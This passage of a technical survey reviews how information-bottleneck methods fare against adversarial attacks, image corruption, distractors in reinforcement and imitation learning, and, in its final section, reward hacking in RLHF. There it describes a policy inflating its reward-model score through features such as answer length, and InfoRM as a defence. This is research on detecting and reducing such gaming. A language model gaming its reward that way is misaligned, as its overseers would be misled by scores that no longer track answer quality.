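If the score is linear, one reason training might settle on such a rule is that x₂ helps when x₁ is near zero. A score based on x₁ alone is then close to zero, so the prediction is uncertain. Because x₂ usually has the right sign, giving it a small weight lowers the average cross-entropy. A very large weight on x₁ would make this benefit negligible, but the VIB penalty discourages large values in the state.

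In an appendix, Korshunova and colleagues tested VIB on another toy problem from earlier work on adversarial robustness. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another 100 features are Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can reverse the means of the Gaussian features but cannot change the sign of the first feature. They expected compression to make VIB rely on the first feature. VIB was more robust than a linear classifier, but only when they averaged its predictions over several noisy states.

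The exact objective does not support their expectation. The sum of the 100 Gaussian features has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A one-bit state that stores this sign leaves 0.015 bits of uncertainty about the label, compared with 0.286 bits for a state that stores the first feature. Both states incur the same penalty, so the exact bottleneck favors the fragile features, and no value of β makes it favor the first feature. If we take the first feature as the invariant one, this is a partially informative (PIIF) problem.

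### Bottlenecks with extra terms

Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, also consider existing bottleneck methods weak against attacks, and attribute this to the noise that these methods add to the state. They instead estimate I(Z;X) with a second network, which is trained to raise the estimate while the encoder is trained to lower it. The word "adversarial" in the title refers to this opposed training. They report that their method resists attacks better than several competing bottleneck methods. Their most robust networks were trained with β near the bend in the curve of prediction against compression. For clean labels, the exact optimum at that bend is a copy of the label.

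Their estimate of I(Z;X) comes from a lower bound, so a low value does not prove that the state contains little information about the image, just as a failed probe would not.

Korshunova and colleagues suggest combining the bottleneck with adversarial training or a penalty on the curvature of the loss. A penalty on Fisher information would also encourage smoothness directly. For a state f(x) with added Gaussian noise of variance σ², the Fisher information about the input is the squared size of the derivative of f, divided by σ². Unlike mutual information, it measures how strongly the state responds to a small change in a particular image.

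#### CausalIB

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, attribute the bottleneck's weakness under attack to spurious correlations. In their causal diagram, style S, such as colour or background, affects both the image and the prediction:

`X ← S → Y`

To separate style from content, Hua and colleagues use an instrumental variable, which is independent of S and affects Y only through X. Statisticians use such a variable to estimate the effect of X on Y when they cannot observe S. Here, the variable is Gaussian noise added to the network's internal features. Their method, CausalIB, adds noise several times for each image and divides each change in the output by the noise that produced it. It then penalises differences between these ratios, in addition to the usual VIB penalty.

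The causal interpretation is doubtful because Y here is the network's own output. The ratios measure how the network responds to its features, whether those features describe content or style. In the linear model that Hua and colleagues use to derive the method, the ratio is the same for every noise draw, so the penalty is zero even if the prediction depends heavily on style. In a real network, the penalty probably encourages a smoother response to the features, which could still help against attacks.

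The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks, one of which does not use gradients.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| VIB | 91.9 | 22.8 | 18.6 |
| CausalIB | 91.8 | 35.9 | 28.7 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 85.4 | 61.2 | Not reported |

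CausalIB scores about 10 points higher than VIB under AutoAttack but far lower than adversarial training under PGD. On unaltered images, it scores about 6 points higher than adversarial training.

On MNIST, Hua and colleagues also tested the two penalties separately. Under PGD, accuracy was 39.0% with the information penalty alone, 16.9% with the causal penalty alone and 53.7% with both. Increasing the causal penalty's weight from 0.05 to 1 reduced accuracy from 53.7% to 20.5%. They also report 95.1% on MNIST under AutoAttack, but with a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 50/255 for PGD. At this lower limit, even the plain network scored 56.0%.

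#### Checks for gradient obfuscation

Hua and colleagues cite several observations as evidence that CausalIB's robustness does not come from gradient obfuscation. Its accuracy is higher under the one-step attack than under PGD, as expected if the stronger attack works properly. It is also higher under black-box attacks than under white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients. Accuracy falls to chance or below when the permitted change to the image is very large.

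Under PGD, CausalIB scored almost the same in the black-box test (36.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points) as in the white-box test (35.9%). Under the one-step attack, VIB scored 39.4% in the black-box test and 41.9% in the white-box test. The white-box attack did less damage to VIB even though it had more information, which suggests that VIB's gradients were misleading.

A defence can pass all these checks and still owe its apparent robustness to obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of parametric noise injection, which adds noise inside the network and has none of the five usual signs of obfuscation. The tests used adversarially trained networks for 100 ImageNet classes, with a limit of 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, adding noise to the layer outputs appeared to raise accuracy from 50.9%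 to 55.1%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 noise draws at each step, accuracy fell to 42.6%, so the noise had made the network about 8 points less robust.

VIB and CausalIB also add noise inside the network, although the example is not itself a bottleneck. Hua and colleagues report no attack that averages gradients over this noise. Their 28.7% is more credible than the PGD result alone would be because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free component, but random variation in the network's outputs can make that component unreliable too. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the usual checks, and warn that even this may not catch every case.

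*Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* (Yan, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a journal version, extends the experiments to Tiny-ImageNet and vision transformers. It also reports that CausalIB improves robustness when combined with adversarial training. This combination could be more useful than CausalIB alone, because the original method was far behind adversarial training.

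### Random corruption and replaced backgrounds

The smallest sufficient state may be the wrong goal when images are randomly corrupted. Suppose the shape of an animal and the texture of its fur each identify the species in clear photographs. A network can compute a state that copies the label from texture alone or from both features, and the bottleneck objective has the same value either way. Blur removes the texture, so a network that uses only texture fails, while one that uses both may still recognise the animal.

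Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, therefore want the state to contain every signal that correlates with the target. They add a second state, Zₙ, for everything else in the image, and

minimise H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X) + I(Zₙ;Y) − α I(X;Z,Zₙ).

The third term keeps information about the label out of Zₙ, and the last term favors Z and Zₙ together containing enough information to reconstruct the image. Any part of the image that helps to predict the label therefore has to go into Z. In practice, a trained decoder reconstructs the image, and further networks enforce the separation.

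This aim conflicts with the hope that a bottleneck will discard spurious features. Green pasture also correlates with the label, so the objective rewards storing it in Z. A redundant clue helps if corruption removes another clue, but it does harm if its own correlation with the label reverses.

The table shows error rates in per cent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The corrupted test sets contain 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise, at five levels of severity. PixMix augments training data by mixing images with fractals and other patterns.

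| Training method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, corrupted (average) | CIFAR-10, most severe corruption | CIFAR-100, corrupted (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.1 | 16.0 | 26.5 | 41.3 |
| VIB | 6.0 | 15.2 | 24.9 | 42.2 |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck | 5.0 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 35.8 |
| PixMix | 5.4 | 10.3 | 14.9 | 32.0 |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck with PixMix | 4.7 | 8.1 | 11.4 | 28.8 |

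VIB alone makes little difference, scoring 0.8 points better than cross-entropy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points worse on corrupted CIFAR-100. The extended method does clearly better than both, though PixMix does better still by using extra images. Combining the extended method with PixMix gives the lowest errors. On ImageNet, the extended method helps much less, reducing the corruption error from 65.9% to 65.2% in one vision transformer and from 58.6% to 57.5% in a larger one.

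#### Replacing the background

Jeong and colleagues also used the Backgrounds Challenge, which places the main object of one ImageNet photograph on the background of another. The object stays the same while the background changes, which is close to the test missing for camera-trap photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smaller vision transformer.

| Test image | Cross-entropy | Nuisance-extended bottleneck |
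|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 77.8 | 80.5 |
| Background only | 20.3 | 17.8 |

Accuracy rises by 2.7 points on random backgrounds and by 2.0 points when the new background still fits the class, so most of the gain seems to come from handling pasted images better. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of background, which measures reliance on the background's class, shrinks only from 8.5 to 7.8 points, and from 7.3 to 7.1 in the larger network.

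When the object is removed, the extended method identifies the class less often, which is further evidence that it uses the background somewhat less. Jeong and colleagues did not include VIB in this comparison, so the improvement could come from the reconstruction or the second state rather than the information penalty.

#### A guarantee against small changes

The experiments used randomised smoothing to test resistance to attacks. This method gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image within a certain distance can alter it. Gradient obfuscation cannot inflate the measured robustness because the method does not involve an attack.

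At a distance of 0.1, the guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.8% for the extended method and 39.6% for VIB. That distance is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, about 17 times as far.

#### Compression without labels

*Compressive Visual Representations* (Lee, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) applies Fischer's conditional penalty to SimCLR and BYOL, two methods that learn from unlabelled photographs. Both methods crop and recolour a photograph at random to produce two views of it, and train the network to give the views matching states. The second view replaces the target Y, so the penalty applies to information that one view does not share with the other. Two crops of a cow in a field usually both contain grass, so the penalty tends not to remove the background.

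They then trained a linear classifier on each learned state with ImageNet labels. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | SimCLR | SimCLR with compression | BYOL | BYOL with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet-C (synthetic corruptions) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet-R (changes of style) | 18.3 | 19.6 | 24.4 | 25.8 |
| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds and viewpoints) | 18.7 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 25.5 |

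The compressed versions did better on all seven robustness benchmarks that Lee and colleagues tried, though the gains are small. *Compressive Visual Representations* concludes that compression consistently improves both accuracy and robustness to shifts. An experiment with shorter training suggests that much of the benefit comes from the noisy state. On corrupted images, SimCLR scored 32.9%, compared with 35.8% with noise alone and 36.7% with noise and the best penalty weight, so noise alone gave about three quarters of the total gain. On ImageNet-R, noise alone gave no gain. Accuracy there was 17.8% for SimCLR, 17.6% with noise alone and 18.2% with the penalty. Training collapsed at twice the best penalty weight.

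Lee and colleagues also offer an explanation based on smoothness. Their penalty brings the states of two views of the same photograph closer together, which should make the encoder change less abruptly near the training images. They stress that this is not a proof, because the penalty lowers only a lower bound on the encoder's steepest rate of change, and a guarantee would need an upper bound. They did not test attacked images.

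### Noisy labels

Label noise corrupts the target and leaves the image intact. In *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a plain network and VIB on CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels. With 50% symmetric noise, which spreads wrong labels evenly over the classes, the plain network reached 79.4% accuracy and VIB 10.0%. With 40% asymmetric noise, where some mistakes are more likely than others, the plain network reached 77.8% and VIB 73.8%.

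Huang and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is vulnerable because it preserves information about the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. The 10.0% result is weak evidence for this, because it is exactly the accuracy of guessing among ten classes, and they describe it as a training collapse. A network that had memorised a training set with half its labels wrong would probably still recognise many test images.

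The exact objective does not predict a collapse here either. If half of the labels are right and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine classes, Wu and colleagues' condition guarantees that an informative state scores better than a constant one at any β below (0.5 − 0.056)², or about 0.2. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.01, so the approximate penalty or the training procedure must have caused the collapse. A lower β might have avoided it.

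The experiment on a citation network fits the memorisation explanation better. With 40% label noise, the accuracy of a graph version of the bottleneck rose to 69.5% in the first 20 passes through the data, then fell to 55.1% by the hundredth. The model apparently learned the general pattern first and the individual errors later, and the information penalty did not prevent it from learning those errors.

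The paper's own method, LaT-IB, learns one state for the correct labels and another for the errors. On the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, it reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for VIB. A method that corrected the labels before training VIB did better, at 91.2%.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the networks trained on these human labels. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.05, LaT-IB kept 64.4% accuracy and VIB kept 43.3%. But they used only the one-step attack, which five years earlier had made VIB look much more robust on MNIST than it was, so LaT-IB's accuracy under a stronger attack could be much lower.

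## Experiments with agents that learn a state from observations

Unlike an image classifier, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. The agent computes its learned state from past observations and actions, and a policy chooses the next action based on that state. The target of the bottleneck depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the target can be the future reward. In a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, the target is usually the next observation or the next state. In imitation learning, it is the action that an expert took.

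Researchers call the irrelevant parts of an observation distractors. The Distracting Control Suite, a common test, adds moving video backgrounds, camera shake and colour changes to simulated control tasks.

The target determines whether a moving background counts as relevant. Suppose one bit of the background keeps its value from one frame to the next 90% of the time and has no effect on reward. The bit carries 0.53 bits of information about the next frame, so if the next frame is the target, storing it lowers the objective at any β below 0.53. If the target is future reward, the bit carries no information about it, and storing it raises the objective at any positive β.

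### Which distractors a controller can ignore

Achille and Soatto extend their invariance result to control in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*. Let Xₜ now stand for the whole history of observations and actions up to time t, Rₜ₊ₖ for the reward k steps later, and A for the actions in between. For each time t, the objective is to

minimise Σₖ H(Rₜ₊ₖ|Zₜ,A) + β I(Zₜ;Xₜ).

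They argue that if the state is sufficient for predicting every future reward under any sequence of actions, some optimal policy depends on the history only through that state. With a noisy encoder, the policy uses the whole distribution over states, not a single sample. The state can therefore omit the colour of any pixel irrelevant to reward.

The paper gives the bound on nuisance information and the control result separately. Combining them requires a condition that involves the actions. If M is the relevant part of the history and N the distractor, a sufficient state can ignore N when

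R ⊥ N | M, A,

meaning that the distractor adds nothing about future rewards once the relevant history and the actions are known.

A state trained without access to the actions can keep the non-causal part of the observations and drop the causal part. Suppose a robot earns a reward for pressing the button, left or right, that a lamp indicates. The operator who collects the training data always presses the correct button when the radio is off, and presses at random when it is on. If the radio is on half the time, it carries 0.31 bits of information about the reward. A state trained to predict reward without the action would record the radio and omit the lamp, because the lamp alone carries no information about whether the operator succeeded. If the predictor also receives the action, the radio adds no information, because the lamp and the action together determine the reward.

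Even this condition does not always make a distractor safe to ignore. The proof compares sequences of actions fixed in advance, but a real policy can react to later observations. Suppose an agent can take 0.7 points now, or wait and bet on a coin for 1 point, and a sign shows whether someone will uncover the coin before the bet. Any fixed plan to wait and bet on heads wins half the time, whatever the sign shows, so the sign is independent of the reward given the actions. But the agent should wait only if the sign shows that it will see the coin.

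The state also needs to predict its own next value. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a criterion that includes this. A bisimulation groups histories together only if they give the same distribution of immediate rewards under every action and the same probabilities of moving to each group at the next step. Histories with different signs lead to different groups, one in which the agent knows the coin and one in which it doesn't, so a bisimulation separates them. An agent can still act optimally if it knows only which group of the coarsest bisimulation its history belongs to. Because the groups have to preserve the rewards, they may still record things that no decision depends on, such as a bonus that the agent receives whatever it does.

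### What the penalty charges for

In imitation learning, the distractor often satisfies the independence condition. A person who teleoperates a robot arm to pick up a green block looks at the block and ignores the table. Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, assume that the robot's input splits into a relevant part M and a nuisance N, and that the expert's action depends only on M. They apply the chain rule to the bottleneck penalty:

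I(Z;X) = I(Z;M) + I(Z;N|M).

Only the last term is worth penalising, because it measures the information the state keeps about the nuisance beyond what the relevant part already determines. Penalising the other term, I(Z;M), would discourage keeping information that the robot needs.

How much that extra penalty reduces accuracy depends on β. Suppose the correct action is the position of the block, which has a standard deviation of about 10 cm. We measure position in units of that standard deviation and train with half the squared error as the loss. If the position and the state are both Gaussian and information is measured in nats, the best trade-off leaves a mean squared error equal to β. At β = 0.01, the typical error is therefore a tenth of the standard deviation, or 1 cm, which could be enough to miss the block, as long as the encoder keeps adding noise.

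At any positive β, the exact optimum discards a nuisance that adds no information about the action, so in theory one could choose a tiny β and lose almost no precision. Parekh and colleagues argue that this fails in practice. If β is too small, training does little to remove a nuisance that happens to predict the action in the demonstrations. Such accidental correlations are likely because a robot often learns from a few dozen demonstrations. If β is too large, the state loses information that the policy needs.

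Penalising I(Z;N|M) directly would require knowing which inputs are nuisances. It would also not discourage the state from encoding a nuisance that M determines completely. If a red block always stood exactly 5 cm to the left of the green one, I(Z;N|M) would be zero even for a state that recorded only the red block's position.

#### A learned mask

Parekh and colleagues drop the information penalty and multiply every input by the same learned matrix, which they call a mask. Its entries are positive and each row sums to one, so a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the others. Training uses only the ordinary imitation loss.

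The example has two input features, x₁ and x₂. The expert uses only x₁, and x₂ is x₁ plus noise. Any weight on x₂ adds noise to the state, so the imitation loss favours x₁. An ordinary linear regression with enough data would also put no weight on x₂, so any advantage of the mask must come from limited data or from how training proceeds. The limit on row weights is also weaker than it looks, because the policy network can scale small values back up.

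They tested the mask in simulation on picking up a block, pushing a block and rotating a Rubik's cube, with four distractor objects on the table. Each policy learned from 100 to 150 demonstrations on a wooden table. The test scene had a marble table, changed lighting and blocks of different appearance. The input combined camera features, the robot's own position and bounding boxes for the objects. Four other methods received the same input:

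- plain behaviour cloning, which predicts the expert's action directly;
- a variational autoencoder whose decoder predicts the action, which makes it close to a variational information bottleneck (VIB);
- CLASS, which gives similar states to observations followed by similar actions;
- VINN, which averages the actions from the most similar demonstrations.

CLASS and VINN had an advantage, because half of their training demonstrations came from the test scene.

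Across 100 trials per scene, the mask did best on all three tasks on the wooden table. In the changed scene, every method's success fell by at least 45%. The mask still did significantly better than the others, except on pushing with one of the two policy types, where CLASS was slightly ahead. Plots show the mask's weights concentrating on the robot, the target object and the goal as training progresses. Some camera features kept small weights. Parekh and colleagues think this caused much of the drop in success, because camera features mix relevant and irrelevant content and change a lot with the table and the light.

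The experiments on a real robot arm used 20 to 25 training demonstrations per task, and after training the table was covered with a white sheet. The mask significantly outperformed behaviour cloning and the autoencoder, but was only slightly better than CLASS. The size of the overall gain is unclear because the abstract reports an improvement of at least 30% in changed environments, while the introduction gives about 9%.

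The autoencoder's poor results are modest evidence against a bottleneck in this setting. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) includes a more direct test on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions. Adding the VIB penalty to each visual token, the vector that represents one patch of the image, lowers the success rate even though β is only 4 × 10⁻⁸. Limiting the number of tokens that reach the policy, and selecting them according to the instruction, raises average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. This method also restricts information, but unlike the VIB penalty it depends on the instruction. These figures measure task success, so they do not show how much either method relies on the background.

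### When the expert's last action is the spurious feature

The expert's previous action is usually a very good predictor of the next one, because people tend to continue what they are doing. A network trained on histories can therefore reach a low error by repeating the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. When the agent acts on its own, the last action in its history is one it chose itself, so a car that has learned to copy may stop and never start again.

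de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, had identified the general problem a year earlier. They found that giving an imitator more information could make it perform worse, both in standard control tasks and in realistic driving.

The ordinary bottleneck can favour copying. Suppose a traffic light is red or green equally often and keeps its colour from one moment to the next 95% of the time. The driver always obeys the light, and the camera reads its current colour correctly 90% of the time.

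| Learned state | Information kept about the input (bits) | Uncertainty left about the expert's action (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's reading of the light | 1 | 0.47 |
| Previous action | 1 | 0.29 |

The previous action has the lower objective at every β. If the camera were perfect, the light would determine the action and the previous action would add nothing, so the features would be fully informative (FIIF). With an imperfect camera, the previous action adds information about the action, as the background does in the Gaussian example where the penalty makes the predictor keep the wrong feature.

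A more specific penalty, I(Z;A₋|A), can distinguish the two states. It measures how much the state Z reveals about the previous action A₋ beyond what the current action A already reveals. It is zero for the camera reading and 0.29 bits for the copy. If we add this term to the objective with a weight above about 0.64, the camera reading scores better than the copy. But to choose this penalty, someone has to know in advance that the previous action is the problem.

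The published remedies also rely on knowledge that a penalty on I(Z;X) does not use. De Haan and colleagues identify which inputs cause the expert's actions through targeted interventions, in which the imitator either acts in the environment or asks the expert what to do. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* assumes that the previous action is the misleading input, so its imitator can learn from recorded demonstrations alone. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) changes the network's architecture to remove the shortcut. None of these results shows that an information penalty alone reduces copying, and the traffic-light example gives a reason to doubt that it would.

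### Reinforcement learning in new levels

The early reinforcement-learning studies tested whether compression helps an agent in levels or conditions it did not see in training. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, expected the penalty to help most at the start of training. At that stage, the agent has seen only situations close to its starting point, so accidental correlations are common, and its estimates of which actions are good are still noisy.

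The method adds the VIB penalty to an actor-critic agent, which has one network that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. The target is the agent's own action, weighted by how much better it turned out than the critic estimated. Training therefore favors a state that keeps whatever distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

VIB also adds noise, which harms agents more than image classifiers. An agent that acts on a noisy state may make a fatal mistake and miss all later rewards. The training signal also becomes less reliable if the critic is noisy or if the noise during a policy update differs from the noise when the agent acted. Igl and colleagues therefore switch the noise off while the agent collects data and when the critic makes its estimates. They update the policy with a mixture of noisy and noise-free gradients.

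They tested this on Multiroom, a grid world with an unlimited supply of training levels, and on Coinrun, a platform game with a fixed set of training levels and separate test levels. The combined method did significantly better than the previous best on both. They report that the bottleneck and the selective noise also each helped on their own.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from removing information. Igl and colleagues point out that if the mixture contains only noise-free gradients, the method reduces to a penalty on the squared size of the state's values, which can shrink without any loss of information. They also acknowledge that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data distribution changes, but they assume it will usually help because most environments follow consistent rules such as the laws of physics.

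*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gradually increases β during training so that the policy can adapt as the encoder becomes noisier. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a policy trained this way coped with test parameters more than ten times as large as those in training. The paper also reports gains in a maze and on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

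These results are useful for understanding generalisation, but they concern non-causal inputs only indirectly. A change in the cart's dynamics alters what the actions do, and a new Coinrun level changes relevant and irrelevant features together. The video-distractor tests are more direct because they change the background but not the task.

### World models and moving backgrounds

World models have particular difficulty with video backgrounds because many learn by reconstructing the observation. Dreamer, a widely used family of world models, assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the current image. Freed and colleagues explain that this assumption pushes the model to keep irrelevant details in the state. In a driving task, for example, reconstructing the leaves on a tree counts as much as reconstructing a traffic light of the same size.

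A narrow state does not solve this, and can make it worse. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies models that infer from unlabelled videos a short code, or latent action, for what happened between two frames. The model has to reconstruct the next frame from the current frame and this code. Earlier work had shown that, in the linear case, the code keeps the directions with the largest variance. Suppose the code is a single number, and the arm's movement changes the frame with variance 1 while the background changes it with variance 4 in a different direction. The best code then describes the background, because this leaves an error of 1, while describing the arm would leave an error of 4.

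Lee and colleagues prove, for the linear model, that if the background's changes affect every direction of the observation, no optimal code is independent of the next background. They assume that the background evolves independently of the agent's actions and that whoever made the videos did not react to it, so it has almost no relevance to the task. The code still carries information about the background because the model has no other source of information about the next one.

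They checked this on robot videos in which the same movement appears with two different robot bodies. They computed the code from the first robot's current frame and the second robot's next frame, then had the model use it to continue the first robot's video. The model produced a frame that looked like the second robot. Image quality was 7.3 decibels lower than in normal reconstruction when measured against the first robot's actual next frame, but only 1.9 decibels lower when measured against the second robot's next frame.

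The effective remedies change what the model has to predict. Lee and colleagues analyse two, neither of which uses a mutual-information penalty. In the first, the model computes the code from one version of a scene and uses it to reconstruct another version with a different background, so only changes common to both versions are useful. The second trains the code to predict something the background barely affects, such as the true action or the motion of objects in the image. Both remedies kept the code consistent across backgrounds in a small nonlinear grid world and improved control on the Distracting Control Suite.

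*Segment to Focus* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using a mask to exclude distractor pixels from the reconstruction loss. Without the mask, the model accurately reproduces the background video, camera shake and random colours, so its latent actions must contain them. With the mask, it stops modelling them. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) learns which regions to reconstruct by training an attention mechanism to predict which action led from one observation to the next. It consistently outperforms DreamerV3 on the Distracting Control Suite and remains competitive on the version without distractors. *TaskSense* also changes the reconstruction target and adds no information penalty.

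#### Bisimulation with a noisy state

Freed and colleagues remove reconstruction. Their method, VIBES, trains the state to predict the reward and the next state. A second network, the adversary, predicts the next state from the full history. If the adversary does better than a prediction from the current state alone, the current state must be missing information from the history, and training pushes the encoder to add it.

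Freed and colleagues prove that the objective equals a constant minus two non-negative terms. The first is the information about the reward and the next state that the history holds but the current state lacks. The second is the error of the prediction networks. Both terms measure what is missing from the state, so the objective does not penalise superfluous information. A state that tracks the entire background can score perfectly, because it can predict its own next value as well as the adversary can. They say explicitly that their theorems do not imply that the state discards distractors.

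A fixed limit on capacity pushes the encoder to discard non-causal parts of its input. The encoder outputs a vector of norm 1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each unit. This resembles VIB without β or the penalty term. The limit may not be very tight. If the state had 32 units, it could carry up to about 133 bits at each time step, more than enough for a rough description of the background.

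VIBES nevertheless achieved the highest average return on the Distracting Control Suite, significantly above earlier methods, and without the image augmentations that many of them need. On robot manipulation in front of realistic indoor scenes, it did about as well as a version of DreamerV3 with more than three times as many parameters. It also performed well on a simulated 100-link swimmer whose observations are 401 numbers instead of images. These scores are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they do not show how much of its performance comes from the noise and how much from dropping reconstruction.

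### The cost of penalising every change

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) penalises changes in a world model's predictions when the background changes. It uses a simulator that can show the same physical situation in two different contexts. The penalty is the squared distance between the two predictions, not a mutual information, so the experiment tests the general idea of invariance and bears only indirectly on the bottleneck.

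The penalty worked well when the model received the physical variables directly. In Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, the input also included nuisance variables that were strongly correlated with the position of contact during training. This correlation was reversed at test time, and an ordinary model's squared error rose to about 2.9 times its normal level. The penalty reduced the error under the reversed correlation by 44% and 55% in two training runs, but increased the error under normal conditions by about 4%. Some increase is to be expected, because the physical variables contained sensor noise, and the nuisance variables could help correct for it as long as the correlation held.

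When the model had to learn its state from images, the penalty was less successful. It reduced how much the predicted effects of actions changed with the background, by 20% in one setting and 46–47% in another, but the model became worse at predicting both what would happen and what difference an action would make. In the first setting, when Resani and Shi decoded the predictions into pixels, the background's influence did not fall.

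They traced the problem to how the learned state stores physical information. Two directions of the state accounted for about 99.8% of the physical error, and a version of the penalty left 10–19% more error in those directions. The penalty treated all directions alike, so the model could satisfy much of it in directions that had little to do with the block. Mutual information does not depend on the scale of each direction, but it has a related weakness, because a bit about the block's position counts the same as a bit about the background.

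Training on the physical effects of actions reduced the background's influence more than the penalty did. Resani and Shi ran the simulator twice from the same saved state, once with an action and once with a reference action, and trained the model to predict the difference between the two outcomes. In a task where a robot finger pushes a block, this model's predicted effects were about 66% less sensitive to the background than those of a model trained on the same data without the comparison, even though it used no invariance penalty. Training this way from the start gave the model's ordinary predictions 51–53% more error in changed environments. Fine-tuning an already trained model this way changed that error by between −4% and +2% and still improved the predicted effects of actions.

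## Experiments with reward models for language models

Developers often train a language model on human preferences in two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, here called the policy, to write answers with high scores. The reward model only approximates what people want, so the policy can raise its score through features that merely accompanied good answers in the training data, such as length. Researchers call this reward hacking. Typically, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

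Optimising a policy against the reward model is a harder test than a shifted test set, because the optimisation exploits any spurious feature the reward model still uses. Suppose the score is quality plus 0.2 times length, each measured in standard deviations of the training answers. If quality and length are independent, the length term changes only about 6% of the rankings in the training data. But a policy that can improve quality by one standard deviation and add ten standard deviations of padding raises its score twice as much through the padding. The effect is therefore more like an adversarial attack than random corruption. The policy's answers also drift outside the training support, where an information penalty does not directly constrain the state.

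### A bottleneck inside the reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a noisy state between the language model that reads an answer and the small network that scores it. The language model serves as the encoder of a variational information bottleneck (VIB). It turns the prompt and an answer into a noisy state Z, and the small network turns Z into a score r(Z). The predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r(Z₁) − r(Z₂)), where σ is the logistic function. If answer 1 is the preferred one, training minimises

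−log σ(r(Z₁) − r(Z₂)) + β [D(p(z|x₁) ‖ r₀(z)) + D(p(z|x₂) ‖ r₀(z))],

where x₁ and x₂ are the prompt combined with each answer and r₀ is a standard normal distribution. The first term is the cross-entropy of the ranking, and the second is the variational penalty, applied to each answer separately.

The derivation starts from a penalty on I(Z;X|Y), as in Fischer's method, then replaces it with the larger I(Z;X). In the exact objective, this changes only the weight, from β to β/(1 + β).

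The encoder sees one answer at a time, so it cannot store just the winner of a comparison. To predict every possible comparison correctly, the state must hold a score for each answer, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. Any feature that raises this score in the preference data therefore belongs in a sufficient state, whether or not it makes the answer better.

#### The 2024 results

Miao and colleagues first ran a simulation in which a large reward model replaced the human. They used its rankings to train smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each one. With a standard reward model, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell. With InfoRM, both scores rose, even after the experimenters flipped 25% of the training labels.

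They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on real preferences and used GPT-4 as the judge. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 12.0%. Its advantage was smaller against a policy trained with a reward model made by averaging the weights of several others. On AlpacaFarm, whose prompts came from outside the training data, it won 30.3% of comparisons with that policy and lost 29.2%.

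### The 2025 follow-up

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeated the tests on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and drew the reinforcement-learning prompts equally from the two.

On held-out pairs from the training datasets, InfoRM and the standard reward model were about equally accurate. On four outside benchmarks, InfoRM did better with every language model. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama2-7B, but only from 77.3% to 78.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. This pattern would appear if the penalty removed some features that predict preferences only in the training data, but also if the noisy state simply reduced overfitting.

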